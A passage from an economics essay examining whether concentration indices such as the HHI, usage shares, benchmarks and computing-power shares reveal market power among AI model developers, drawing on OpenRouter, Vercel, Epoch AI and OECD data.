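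Both sources have large gaps. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young technology firms, and programming accounts for nearly half of their recent tokens. On Azure, the only widely used models in that period were OpenAI's. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and Fradkin works at both Amazon and Boston University. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a journal version in 2026 that uses only the OpenRouter data. Its abstract repeats the findings on prices and differentiation but not on price elasticity or how many models each firm uses.

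The price gap between open-weight and closed models is hard to reconcile with identical products. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones with the same benchmark score (85% to 91%, depending on what else they held constant). The score alone explained only about a tenth of the variation in log prices.

If the products were identical, a seller charging ten times as much as its rivals would have no customers. Yet closed models had about 75% of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025. The researchers write in their introduction that the open models' share was consistently below 30%, but their detailed results show it rising from about 25% in January to 45% in August before it fell back. Even in August, most tokens came from closed models, which had much cheaper rivals. The share of open-weight models has grown a lot since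 December, at least on Vercel's gateway.

Demirer and colleagues suggest two explanations. Benchmarks may miss differences in what the models can do, or customers may care about other things, such as brand, privacy and support. The second would count as differentiation too, since competition depends on whether customers see two products as the same.

Fradkin gives an example from spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. People still used Claude more on OpenRouter. This may be partly because Gemini 2.5 Pro was new and OpenRouter at first offered only a version with usage limits. But programming apps that used both models continued to send more work to Claude.

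Even the same model can be a somewhat different product depending on which host runs it. In late 2025, at least ten hosts offered each of 14 open-weight models on OpenRouter. In about 14% of cases, a host generated text more than five times as fast as the slowest host of the same model. Faster hosts tended to charge more, but Demirer and colleagues found the spread in prices unexpectedly large for identical weights.

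### Which price, and which share?

Cournot's formula requires a single market price, which AI does not have. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the most expensive tokens cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest. Some of that range comes from products that few people buy, but the prices of popular products also differ greatly. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that customers paid an average of $1.96 per million tokens for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 15 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude cost about 13 times as much, and customers used about 55% more of it.

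If all firms charged the same price per token, each firm's share of tokens would equal its share of spending, so the HHI would be the same by either measure. On Vercel's gateway in July 2026, however, the HHI was more than twice as high by spending as by tokens. If the elasticity of demand were 1, Cournot's formula would give an average margin of 18–20% from token shares and 44–49% from spending shares. The theory can't be used to choose between these estimates, because it assumes a single price, which would make them equal.

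### Posting prices and buying share

AI developers also set prices and serve the resulting demand, whereas firms in Cournot's model choose quantities. Demirer and colleagues found that the prices of closed models changed in only 1.8% of the weeks they observed, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. Weighted by usage, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. The researchers also found that Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices.

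The same HHI can occur with very different margins. Two equal firms with identical products have an HHI of 5,000. If they undercut each other until the price falls to cost, their margins are zero, but if they choose quantities and the elasticity of demand is 2, their margins are 25%.

One argument for keeping the quantity premise is that computing power is scarce. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* assumes strict limits on how much computing power each developer has for running its models. A firm that cannot serve more customers has no reason to cut its price, so margins persist even when price competition is intense. If developers are usually short of computing power, their main decision is how much of it to build or rent, and Cournot's theory becomes a better approximation. But usage shares would then partly reflect developers' access to chips rather than customers' preferences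 among models.

The assumption that firms maximize current profit is also weak. In late August 2025, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that was free in the coding app Roo Code. Within a week it had a very large share of OpenRouter's tokens. Cournot's formula would imply a large margin, although xAI was earning nothing on the free tokens and paying to produce them. For the free versions of chatbots, the margin as a fraction of price cannot be calculated, because the price is zero.

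Giving tokens away may make sense if some customers stay. Aubakirova and colleagues tracked users by the month in which they first tried a model. About 40% of those who started with Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or with Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still active in their fifth month, and later groups left sooner. The researchers think customers stay when a model is the first to do a job they need done, but retention could also reflect habit or the trouble of switching. Whatever the reason, a developer that can keep customers has a reason to give up profit today to attract them, and its usage share will then be a poor guide to its current margin.

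### Where customers of a new model come from

The entry of a new product directly tests logit. If the product takes 20% of the market and nothing else changes, every existing product should lose 20% of its previous share, so bigger rivals should lose more customers than small ones.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, 2025. Fradkin plotted its daily tokens on OpenRouter with those of leading alternatives and found that usage of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell as usage of the new model rose. Usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and a Llama model did not obviously change. Demirer and colleagues describe the older Sonnet's decline as nearly one for one with the newer one's rise. The same thing happened when Claude 4 Sonnet replaced 3.7, though many customers continued to use 3.7.

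Other launches did not visibly take usage from existing models. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly became the most used of the models that Fradkin compared, and none of the others lost usage. Grok Code Fast 1 did not noticeably slow the growth of Claude 4 Sonnet, which many considered the leading programming model.

These are case studies, so anything else that happened in the same weeks could have affected the results. OpenRouter's growth is a particular problem because new customers could hide a model's losses to a newcomer. Between January and April 2025, OpenRouter's traffic rose from about 50 billion tokens a day to more than 250 billion. Its data also wouldn't identify people who used to buy a rival model directly from its developer. The case studies therefore don't establish that Gemini and Grok took nothing from their competitors.

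The evidence against proportional switching is stronger, because use of the older Sonnet fell sharply while the platform as a whole grew. Some customers may have switched without choosing to, for example if app makers changed their default from one Sonnet to the next. Even so, customers did not spread across rivals in proportion to their shares.

When GPT-4o launched in May 2024, the share of Azure's business customers using the two models that had been most popular dropped immediately. But Azure customers had few widely used alternatives to OpenAI, so we can't tell from these data whether GPT-4o would also have taken customers from Anthropic or Google.

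If most of Sonnet's customers consider only other Sonnet models, Anthropic has more room to raise its prices than its share suggests. Usage shares would also mislead an analyst about Anthropic's closest rivals. Logit's rule estimates where customers would go from usage shares alone, without data on actual switching. Applied to the token shares on Vercel's gateway in July 2026, it would send about 36% of the usage leaving Anthropic to DeepSeek and 18% to OpenAI. Nocke and Whinston also use a related formula, constant elasticity of substitution, which doesn't use switching data either and assumes that customers spread in proportion to shares of revenue. DeepSeek would then get at most 25%, because the four developers of open-weight models, including DeepSeek, together had only 8.6% of the spending.

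### Different work, different leaders

Customers don't spread proportionally, partly because they use AI for different things. Demirer and colleagues looked at twelve categories of work on OpenRouter and found no model that led in all of them. At the end of 2025, Google's models led in just over half the categories. Anthropic's models had led in programming until Grok Code Fast 1 arrived.

The categories also differ in how much capability customers buy. The best available model scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index, but the average score was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Across all tokens, even the 90th percentile was about 0.6. Many customers evidently don't think the best model is worth its price for what they do. They may agree on which model is better and still choose differently because they value the improvement differently.

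Customers use different suppliers' models for different purposes. Aubakirova and colleagues found that programming and technology made up more than 80% of the tokens that Anthropic's models processed on OpenRouter in 2025. For DeepSeek, role-play, casual chat and entertainment often made up more than two-thirds. A rival with the same share as DeepSeek, but whose customers were mostly programmers, would therefore have put more competitive pressure on Anthropic.

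This also changes the HHI. Demirer and colleagues calculated it for each category in 2025 and found values of 3,000 to 5,000 for many of them, including programming, health and marketing. For translation it approached 8,000, about the same as in a market split 89 to 11 between two firms. The HHI for all categories combined was much lower than for individual categories, because the leader in one category was often not the leader in another.

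Akimitsu concludes from OpenRouter's overall HHI of about 1,150 that concentration in model usage is modest. That is correct for the platform as a whole, but a customer who needs a programming model has fewer options. The overall HHI could be low even if every category had one dominant supplier.

Demirer and colleagues warn that their categories are not necessarily markets in the legal sense, since a model that does well at marketing could probably also write about finance. They also show that a high HHI need not mean a high price. Translation was the most concentrated category, but its customers paid only 17 cents per million input tokens, compared with $1.40 for search engine optimization. Margins on translation may still be high if the models used for it are also very cheap to run.

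### One model at a time

Firms that use several AI models don't necessarily regard them as interchangeable. On Azure, the proportion of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most firms that used several gave more than 90% of their usage to just one. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation, although a substantial minority sent at least 15% of their usage to a second model.

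Fradkin found more mixing of models in apps. The coding tools Cline and Roo Code both used Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek heavily. The two findings are compatible, because an app combines the choices of thousands of people, each of whom may use only one model. The Azure figures may overstate loyalty, since a firm could be using Claude through another company. They may also overstate how much firms use competing suppliers, because two models on Azure could both be OpenAI's.

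Aggregate shares don't show whether customers rely on one supplier or divide their work among several. Suppose supplier X has 60% of usage and supplier Y has 40%, so the HHI is 5,200. Every customer might send 60% of its requests to X and the rest to Y. All of them could then shift more work to Y as soon as X raised its price. Alternatively, 60% of customers might use only X and the other 40% only Y. X's customers would have to test Y, rewrite their instructions and retrain their staff before switching, so X could raise its price further before it lost many of them.

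### How strongly usage responds to price

Cournot's formula also requires the price elasticity of demand, which usage shares don't contain. Two estimates of it from OpenRouter's data differ by a factor of about 20.

Aubakirova and colleagues plotted each model's total usage against its price and drew a trend line. Models priced 10% lower had only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They conclude that demand responds little to price and that developers of closed models have pricing power in important work.

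The trend line is not good evidence for this because it compares different models without holding their quality constant. Better models tend to cost more and also attract more usage, which hides the customers they lose by being expensive. An elasticity of 0.07 also gives an impossible result in Cournot's formula. Anthropic's 29.8% of tokens on Vercel's gateway would imply a margin of more than 400%, although no firm's margin can exceed 100% of its price.

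Demirer and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing hosts of the same open-weight model. If one host cuts its price while another does not, differences between AI models can't explain the change in their usage. From 32,539 daily observations, they estimated that a 1% lower price goes with 1.11% more tokens for that host. This estimate accounts for lasting differences between hosts and daily changes in each model's popularity. Without those adjustments, the elasticity was 1.08. Ignoring differences in model quality roughly halved it, to 0.55, when they compared all models and hosts on the same date.

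This estimate includes customers who move from one host to another, whereas Cournot's formula uses the response of total usage when every host raises its price. That response must be smaller, since customers would have no cheaper host to move to. The estimate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7 to 1.5. Some of the estimated response may come from OpenRouter's software, which chooses a host for many requests partly by price.

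An elasticity of 1.11 also seems too low for competing hosts. A firm that maximizes profit sets its margin at 1 divided by the elasticity of demand for its own product, which here would be 90%. A margin that large is hard to believe for a service that any firm with enough computing power can copy. The most likely explanation is that daily data capture quick reactions to a price cut but miss customers who take weeks to notice it, test the cheaper host and move.

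None of these elasticities is reliable enough to convert an HHI into a margin. Halving the elasticity doubles the margin in Cournot's formula, and the elasticity for AI as a whole could easily be off by much more than a factor of two.

### Large because they are better

Even if all of Cournot's premises held, a higher HHI would not necessarily be bad for customers. In the 1960s, many economists took the higher profits of concentrated industries as a sign of collusion. Harold Demsetz objected in 1973 that a firm with lower costs or a better product would both grow and earn more, producing the same pattern without collusion. He also pointed out that collusion should raise the profits of an industry's small firms too, since they would also benefit from the higher price, but he found that mainly the large firms earned more.

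Cournot's own theory can illustrate the objection. Suppose that two hosts run the same open-weight model, and that the price in dollars per million tokens is 10 minus their combined daily sales in trillions of tokens. Each host's cost is $4 per million tokens. Each then sells 2 trillion tokens, the price is $6, and the HHI is 5,000. Now one host finds a way to run the model for $2.50. It expands to 3 trillion tokens, and its rival shrinks to 1.5 trillion. The HHI rises to 5,556 and the average margin rises from 33% to 45%. But the price falls to $5.50 and customers buy more, so they are better off.

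A better product can have the same effect as a lower cost. If the leading developer improves its model without raising the price, it will gain users and the HHI will usually rise. The HHI would also rise if that developer paid phone makers to install its assistant by default, so a rise alone doesn't show which of the two happened. *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* (Basu, 2019) notes the same ambiguity in industrial concentration generally.

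Syverson also shows that more competition can increase concentration. In his example, which simplifies a 2008 theory by Marc Melitz and Gianmarco Ottaviano, many firms with different costs sell varieties of a product. When customers become more willing to switch between varieties, the firms with the highest costs can't survive and sales shift to those with the lowest, so concentration rises while margins fall. The average gap between price and cost is proportional to the cube root of γ, which measures how reluctant customers are to switch. Cutting γ to an eighth of its value halves the gap.

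The surviving firms' profits also rise in this example because they sell much more, yet customers are better off. High concentration and high profits together can thus result from competition. Syverson cites many studies of real industries with a similar pattern. In one, searching for sellers became easier for customers, and large, low-cost sellers gained market share even as margins fell.

The same could happen with AI. Routers such as OpenRouter let a developer switch models by changing a line of code. If that leads everyone to move to whichever model is best for its price, the HHI would rise even as it became harder for any supplier to overcharge.

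Syverson concludes that concentration results from competition rather than causing it. Costs, tastes and the ease of switching determine both how concentrated a market is and how large its margins are. Higher concentration can go with either more or less competition, depending on which of these changed. This is why economists who study industries largely stopped comparing prices and profits with concentration, especially across different industries. Steven Berry, Martin Gaynor and Fiona Scott Morton, who gave a similar warning in 2019, insist on studying each industry individually, according to Akimitsu.

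Syverson does not want to ban concentration measures. He explains that they remain popular because an HHI requires only sales data, while measuring a margin requires data on costs. This advantage is even bigger in AI, where developers rarely publish what it costs to run a model. But the HHI can't substitute for the missing cost data. The large price gap between closed and open-weight models doesn't establish market power by itself either, since closed models may cost more to run.

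The efficiency objection also does not settle whether the leading AI developers have market power. A firm can win customers with a better model and then keep them because switching is difficult. Performance data would help show whether the leader's model was better when it gained share. To find out whether difficulty switching keeps customers with the leader, we would need evidence on what they do after a rival catches up.

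### What the index can still do for mergers

The best defence of the HHI is that it helps identify harmful mergers when an authority knows little else. Nocke and Whinston ask how much a merger would have to lower the firms' costs to keep prices from rising. In Cournot's theory, prices stay the same if the merged firm's margin at the old price equals the sum of the two firms' previous margins.

For example, suppose two suppliers each have 10% of a market with an elasticity of 1.5 and a price of $10. Each has a margin of 0.10/1.5, or 6.7%, so its cost is $9.33. After the merger, the combined firm needs a margin of 13.3% to be content with the old price, which means a cost of $8.67. The merger must therefore reduce costs by about 7%. For two equal firms, the general formula is

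required cost saving = √(ΔHHI/2) / (ε − √(ΔHHI/2))

where ΔHHI is the increase in the index, here 2 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 200 points. The level of the HHI does not appear in the formula. How the other 80% of the market is divided makes no difference, as long as the elasticity is the same. With logit demand, the required saving again depends on the merging firms' shares and not on the rest of the market. It is smaller, at about 3% for the same two firms, if all suppliers are alike and each faces an elasticity of 5.

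Nocke and Whinston then tested this on American beer, using other economists' estimates of how customers switch between brands, which did not assume that customers switch in proportion to market shares. They simulated all 390 possible mergers between pairs of five brewers in 39 local markets and found that an extra 100 points of ΔHHI raised the required cost saving by 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points. An extra 1,000 points in the level of the HHI changed the required saving by less than half a percentage point, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

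This supports using the change in the HHI to decide which mergers deserve a closer look, but not inferring market power from its level, such as the 3,064 for AI assistants. It is also uncertain how well the beer result applies to AI, where customers seem to switch much less evenly. A merger between two AI suppliers with 10% each would raise the HHI by 200 points, whoever their customers were. Under logit, 11% of each supplier's departing customers would go to the other. The real figure could be far higher if both specialized in programming, or close to zero if one served programmers and the other served people looking for role-play.

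## Frontier capability and development that usage does not show

Suppose five AI firms each process 20% of all tokens, so the HHI is 2,000. Only firm A has a model that can do the hardest tasks, which make up 5% of tokens. A does all of that work, and its ordinary work makes up another 15% of tokens. The HHI is 10,000 for the hardest tasks and about 2,020 for ordinary work, where A has 16% and the others have 21% each. The overall shares would be the same if all five firms could do every task equally well.

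Overall usage shares might not change even if firm A lost its monopoly on the hardest tasks. If a second firm learned to do those tasks and took half of them, while A took the same amount of ordinary work from that firm, the HHI for the hardest tasks would fall from 10,000 to 5,000, but the overall HHI would stay at 2,000.

Spending shares can hint at a capability lead that token shares don't show. If tokens for the hardest tasks cost ten times as much as ordinary ones, A would have 45% of spending and the HHI would be about 2,770. But A would also have 45% if its model were no better than the others and its customers paid 3.25 times the usual price because they trusted its brand.

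Now suppose all five models are equally capable, but phone makers install one firm's assistant by default. That firm gets 60% of usage and the others get 10% each, so the HHI is 4,000. This is twice the HHI of the market in which a single firm controls the hardest work, even though any firm here could replace any other.

When Korinek and Vipra circulated a first draft of their study in September 2023, OpenAI had a clear technological lead and most of the market. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on people's votes. OpenAI still led in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its having been first.

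### What shares reveal about quality

The logit model of demand makes it possible to work backwards from shares to quality. Under logit, the shares of two products j and k satisfy

λ × ln(sⱼ/sₖ) = (bⱼ − pⱼ) − (bₖ − pₖ)

where b is again quality in dollars, p is price and λ is the variation in tastes. In Sensor Tower's estimates for May 2026, ChatGPT had 46.4% of users and Claude 10.3%. If λ were $1 and the two cost the same, ChatGPT's quality would be $1.51 higher.

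But b includes everything customers value apart from price, such as habit, brand and already being installed. Capability is only one part of b, and we can't separate the parts using shares alone. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability index. That spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 on it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156 and Meta's Muse Spark 155. The uncertainty ranges for these scores overlap almost entirely. Yet ChatGPT had more than four times as many users as Claude and at least 14 times as many as Meta AI.

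### The case for trusting buyers

The best argument for using usage as a proxy for capability is that buyers test models themselves. A company that runs its own documents through two models learns how well each handles its work, which no public benchmark measures, and it has money at stake in the choice. Developers can tune a model to a well-known benchmark but not to thousands of private trials they know nothing about. If buyers then move to whichever model did best, usage shares reflect the combined results of those trials.

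The newsletter Interconnects observes that many people still pay for the most intelligent model even though open models have improved. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 one point above OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and three points above Moonshot's Kimi K3. Anthropic, the developer of the top-scoring model, also had 65% of the spending on Vercel's gateway that month.

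The size of its share is much less informative. OpenAI was one point behind but had less than 24% of the spending. Price explains part of the difference, since Fable 5 cost $2.75 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests and Sol cost $1.04. If customers had used the two models for equal numbers of tasks, Fable 5 would still have received 73% of the spending on them.

The argument also assumes that buyers need the extra capability. Demirer and colleagues found that much of the demand is for models well below the frontier. In June 2026 the five models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which reports on a study by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox. The same study found that closed models still led in reasoning, work with very long texts and complex agent tasks,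 so token counts did not show which models were most capable in these areas.

Revenue pointed the other way, with closed models earning 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. That share fits the closed models' lead in capability better, but it would suggest an enormous lead, and the measured one is a matter of months. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, said that the decision to pay for a closed model depends on the workload, not on the organisation.

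A model's lead also may not show up in usage if another model overtakes it before buyers switch. If a bank needs six months to approve a new model and a lead lasts three, the model will often no longer be the best by the time the bank adopts it. Coding may be an example. In Artificial Analysis's July ranking of models inside coding tools, GPT-5.6 Sol led with 80 points to Fable 5's 77, while Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending on coding through Vercel's gateway. Sol had only just come out, so many customers had probably not tried it yet. Others may have tried it and disagreed with the ranking.

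A shift in usage towards a model is decent evidence that some customers found it better for their work at its price. It is weak evidence about which developer is the most capable, and no evidence about models that customers cannot buy.

### Models that few or no customers can use

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It scored 165 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could buy that month, scored 162. The difference may have been larger in practice. According to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK government's simulated network attacks. Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said in July that no open-weight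 model came close to it at producing working exploits.

Mythos added nothing to web visits or app downloads, and little or nothing to public token counts, but that does not mean Anthropic was behind.

Other developers restrict access too. SC Media reports that OpenAI reserved the strongest defensive cybersecurity features of GPT-5.6 for members of a trusted-access programme, so a usage share for GPT-5.6 combines two products with different capabilities. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on September 30, 2026 and to the public on October 13, so for 13 days all of Google's public usage came from weaker models. Argon scored 166 on Epoch's general index, compared with 157 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from early September.

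Restricting access to a model can also increase its developer's power while keeping the developer's usage share down. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) warns that selective access to the most capable models can favour large firms in cloud computing, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance, and gives Mythos as its latest example. A developer can give one bank an advantage over its competitors by letting it use such a model months before they can.

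Unreleased models are even harder to measure. Epoch's list of models includes AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, which it lists as unreleased and without a score. Outsiders can at best infer what a laboratory has from what it later releases, and by then the laboratory may have used the model in its own research for months.

How much this matters depends on how quickly others catch up. Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months. If it is right, a public ranking of developers could miss a lead of that length.

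### The best model at each price

For models on sale, performance data can show how many developers are competitive without usage data. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025) did this for the OECD in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, using what they call the AI Economic Frontier, the highest performance available at each price. Performance is a weighted index of common benchmarks, and price is what the developer or host charges per token.

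Suppose, for example, that four models are on sale:

| Model | Performance | Price per million tokens | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 60 | $10.00 | Yes |
| X | 55 | $3.00 | Yes |
| Y | 50 | $4.00 | No, because X is better and cheaper |
| Z | 35 | $0.20 | Yes |

If Y had half of all usage, it would dominate the HHI, but a buyer who cared only about benchmark scores and price would have no reason to choose it.

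In its 2026 update, the OECD found that the number of developers with at least one model on the frontier had risen from two to eight in three years. They included large technology companies and specialised newcomers from the United States and China. Most stayed on the frontier for only a few months. From January 2024 to April 2026, the quality-adjusted price of AI models fell by nearly 80%.

The frontier can also change faster than usage shares do. André and colleagues describe how DeepSeek, then almost unknown, released a model in January 2025 that was close to the best available and ten times cheaper to use. DeepSeek's earlier share of usage would not have indicated this. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that eight days of launches had changed its own version of the frontier, which uses cost per task instead of cost per token. GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 cost between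 21 and 31 cents per task, all below the 32-cent mark set a week earlier by the Chinese model GLM-5.2.

This is good evidence of lively competition between released models, but it does not show that all eight developers on the frontier can do the hardest work. A developer with a weak model can be on the frontier if the model is cheap enough. In the example at the start of this section, only A could do the hardest tasks, but all five firms could be on the frontier if the other four sold weaker models at different low prices. Counting the firms that can do those tasks means looking at the top of the frontier and ignoring price.

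Price per token is also an imperfect measure of cost. The OECD notes that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do, so a task can become more expensive while tokens get cheaper. A model that is not for sale has no price, so the frontier, like usage shares, leaves out unreleased models.

### How many months behind

Another way to compare developers is to measure how long followers take to reach a level the leader has already reached. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with a performance index from Artificial Analysis that keeps scores comparable over time. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well.

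On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

These figures depend on the day of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka avoids this problem by measuring the lag at each model's release. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, so it has not steadily shrunk or grown. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lags are longer.

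Epoch AI's index gives a similar result. Since January 2026, open-weight models have been about four months, or eight points, behind closed ones on average. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares the leading open model in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March and GPT-5.5 from April. By October, the best closed models had reached 171.

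The lag also depends on the kind of test. In July, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reported that the UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of about four months on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and about seven months in simulated attacks on whole networks. The institute considers the second result weaker because it comes from fewer scenarios, but long attacks are closer to what worries governments.

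*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. One likely reason for the difference is that some models have seen the public questions, or very similar ones, in training. If so, the private benchmarks measure the gap more accurately, and open models are further behind than most published figures suggest.

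All these comparisons assume that the user has enough hardware or pays a host. Few of the people who can download the strongest open models have the hardware to run them. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla's study found that the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

Gaps between the leading closed developers are smaller and less certain. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174 on Epoch's index, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch can now also estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Astra had a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5, although the two had tied in October. A ranking of developers could therefore easily have put the two in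 the wrong order.

#### Whether the gap closes depends on the scale

A shrinking gap on benchmarks need not mean that developers are becoming equal. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a developer that spends more on training every year with one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods. Starting from the same effective computing power C₀, the fixed-budget developer's grows by a factor of a each year and the other's by a larger factor, b. If P is the performance that a given amount of computing power produces, the gap after t years is

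gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)

On a test with a maximum score of 100%, both developers eventually get close to the maximum, so the gap between their scores shrinks toward zero however fast the leader's spending grows. If performance instead rises with the logarithm of computing power and has no maximum, the gap is t × (log b − log a), which grows forever.

Both scales can describe the same models. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another gets 99.9%. Their benchmark scores differ by less than a point. But if a job has 100 steps, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the job, the first model finishes 37% of jobs and the second 90%. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that an analyst has to decide which scale reflects what users value before judging whether capabilities are converging. The gap hardly matters to someone who checks each short piece of work, but it may determine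 which model someone buys if they want to hand over a week's work.

The benchmarks themselves can also be flawed. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart reported that Epoch had checked a further set of them. It verified one, found three flawed, and couldn't judge four others because they came with too little information. Combining many benchmarks, as Epoch's index does, reduces the effect of any one flawed benchmark, but it doesn't help if most have the same weakness.

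### Shares of computing power

Usage data and benchmarks do not cover work that stays inside a laboratory, so some analysts look at the inputs to development instead. Computing power is the easiest input to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers used at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined, in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

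| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Share of the five (%) | Assistant's share of users, May 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 46.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 10.3 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 16.3 | 1.6–3.3 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 1.6–3.3 |

The HHI for computing power is about 2,220, close to the 2,000 that five equal firms would have. The HHI for the same five developers' users is between about 3,680 and 3,950. Epoch's estimates of computing power are uncertain, especially for Google, whose figure could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million. But even the combination of values within Epoch's 90% ranges that produces the highest HHI gives about 2,810. The capacity to develop AI was therefore more evenly spread among these five than the users were. Adding the developers that Epoch leaves out, such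 as the Chinese ones, would lower the HHI for computing power further.

Much of this computing power is used for development rather than for serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its computing roughly evenly between research and serving users in 2025. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Applying these proportions to the table gives OpenAI about 870,000 H100 equivalents for development and Anthropic more than 595,000. The ratio of OpenAI's development computing to Anthropic's is therefore at most about 1.5 to 1, compared with 4.5 to 1 for users.

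The estimate for Anthropic is weaker than the one for OpenAI because OpenAI disclosed its own electrical capacity, 1.9 gigawatts, while Anthropic's figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. These figures put Anthropic's capacity at about 75% of OpenAI's, but its reported spending on computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's ($6.8 billion against $16.3 billion). Epoch suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for it, since it relies heavily on chips designed by Amazon and Google. Shares of annual spending are a poor substitute for shares of capacity when firms are growing this quickly; OpenAI alone planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

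Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent what they use, so an index of ownership would leave out two of the leading developers almost entirely, though it would help identify who could cut a developer off. Most computing power does not go to frontier development. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, less than half of the 13 million that Nvidia alone had sold by then.

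Training computation also predicts capability only loosely. Epoch roughly estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took almost eight times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, released the following month. Grok 4 scored 147 on the capability index and GPT-5 scored 150. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148 in January 2026 with about a tenth of GPT-5's computation. Followers can train with less computation because methods improve and they can learn from what the leaders publish.

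A country's share of computing power also doesn't show how capable its developers are. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power firms have installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. Yet the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind the best closed model on sale, a smaller gap than the computing shares alone would suggest. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how far it was behind the best model overall, including unreleased ones.

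## Changing shares and how competition law reads them

AI usage shares can change so much within a year that a concentration index soon becomes outdated. Kantrowitz (2026), in *New Data*, reported Apptopia's estimates of assistants' shares of daily US chatbot app users in January 2025 and January 2026.

| Assistant | January 2025 (%) | January 2026 (%) | Part of the year's growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
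| ChatGPT | 69.1 | 45.3 | 30 |
| Gemini | 14.7 | 25.1 | 32 |
| Grok | 1.6 | 15.2 | 24 |
| All others | 14.6 | 14.4 | 14 |

The three named shares give an HHI of about 4,990 in the first month and 2,910 in the second, the same as 2.0 and 3.4 firms of equal size would give. The other apps make little difference, because the index would have fallen by about 1,870 points even if they were many tiny firms in the first month and a single firm in the second.

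### A falling index in a growing market

The market grew by 152% over the same year, according to Kantrowitz. If that figure also refers to daily users, then for every 100 users in January 2025 there were 252 a year later, and ChatGPT's count rose from 69 to 114. The last column of the table shows each app's share of the increase. ChatGPT's share was 30%, nearly as much as Gemini's.

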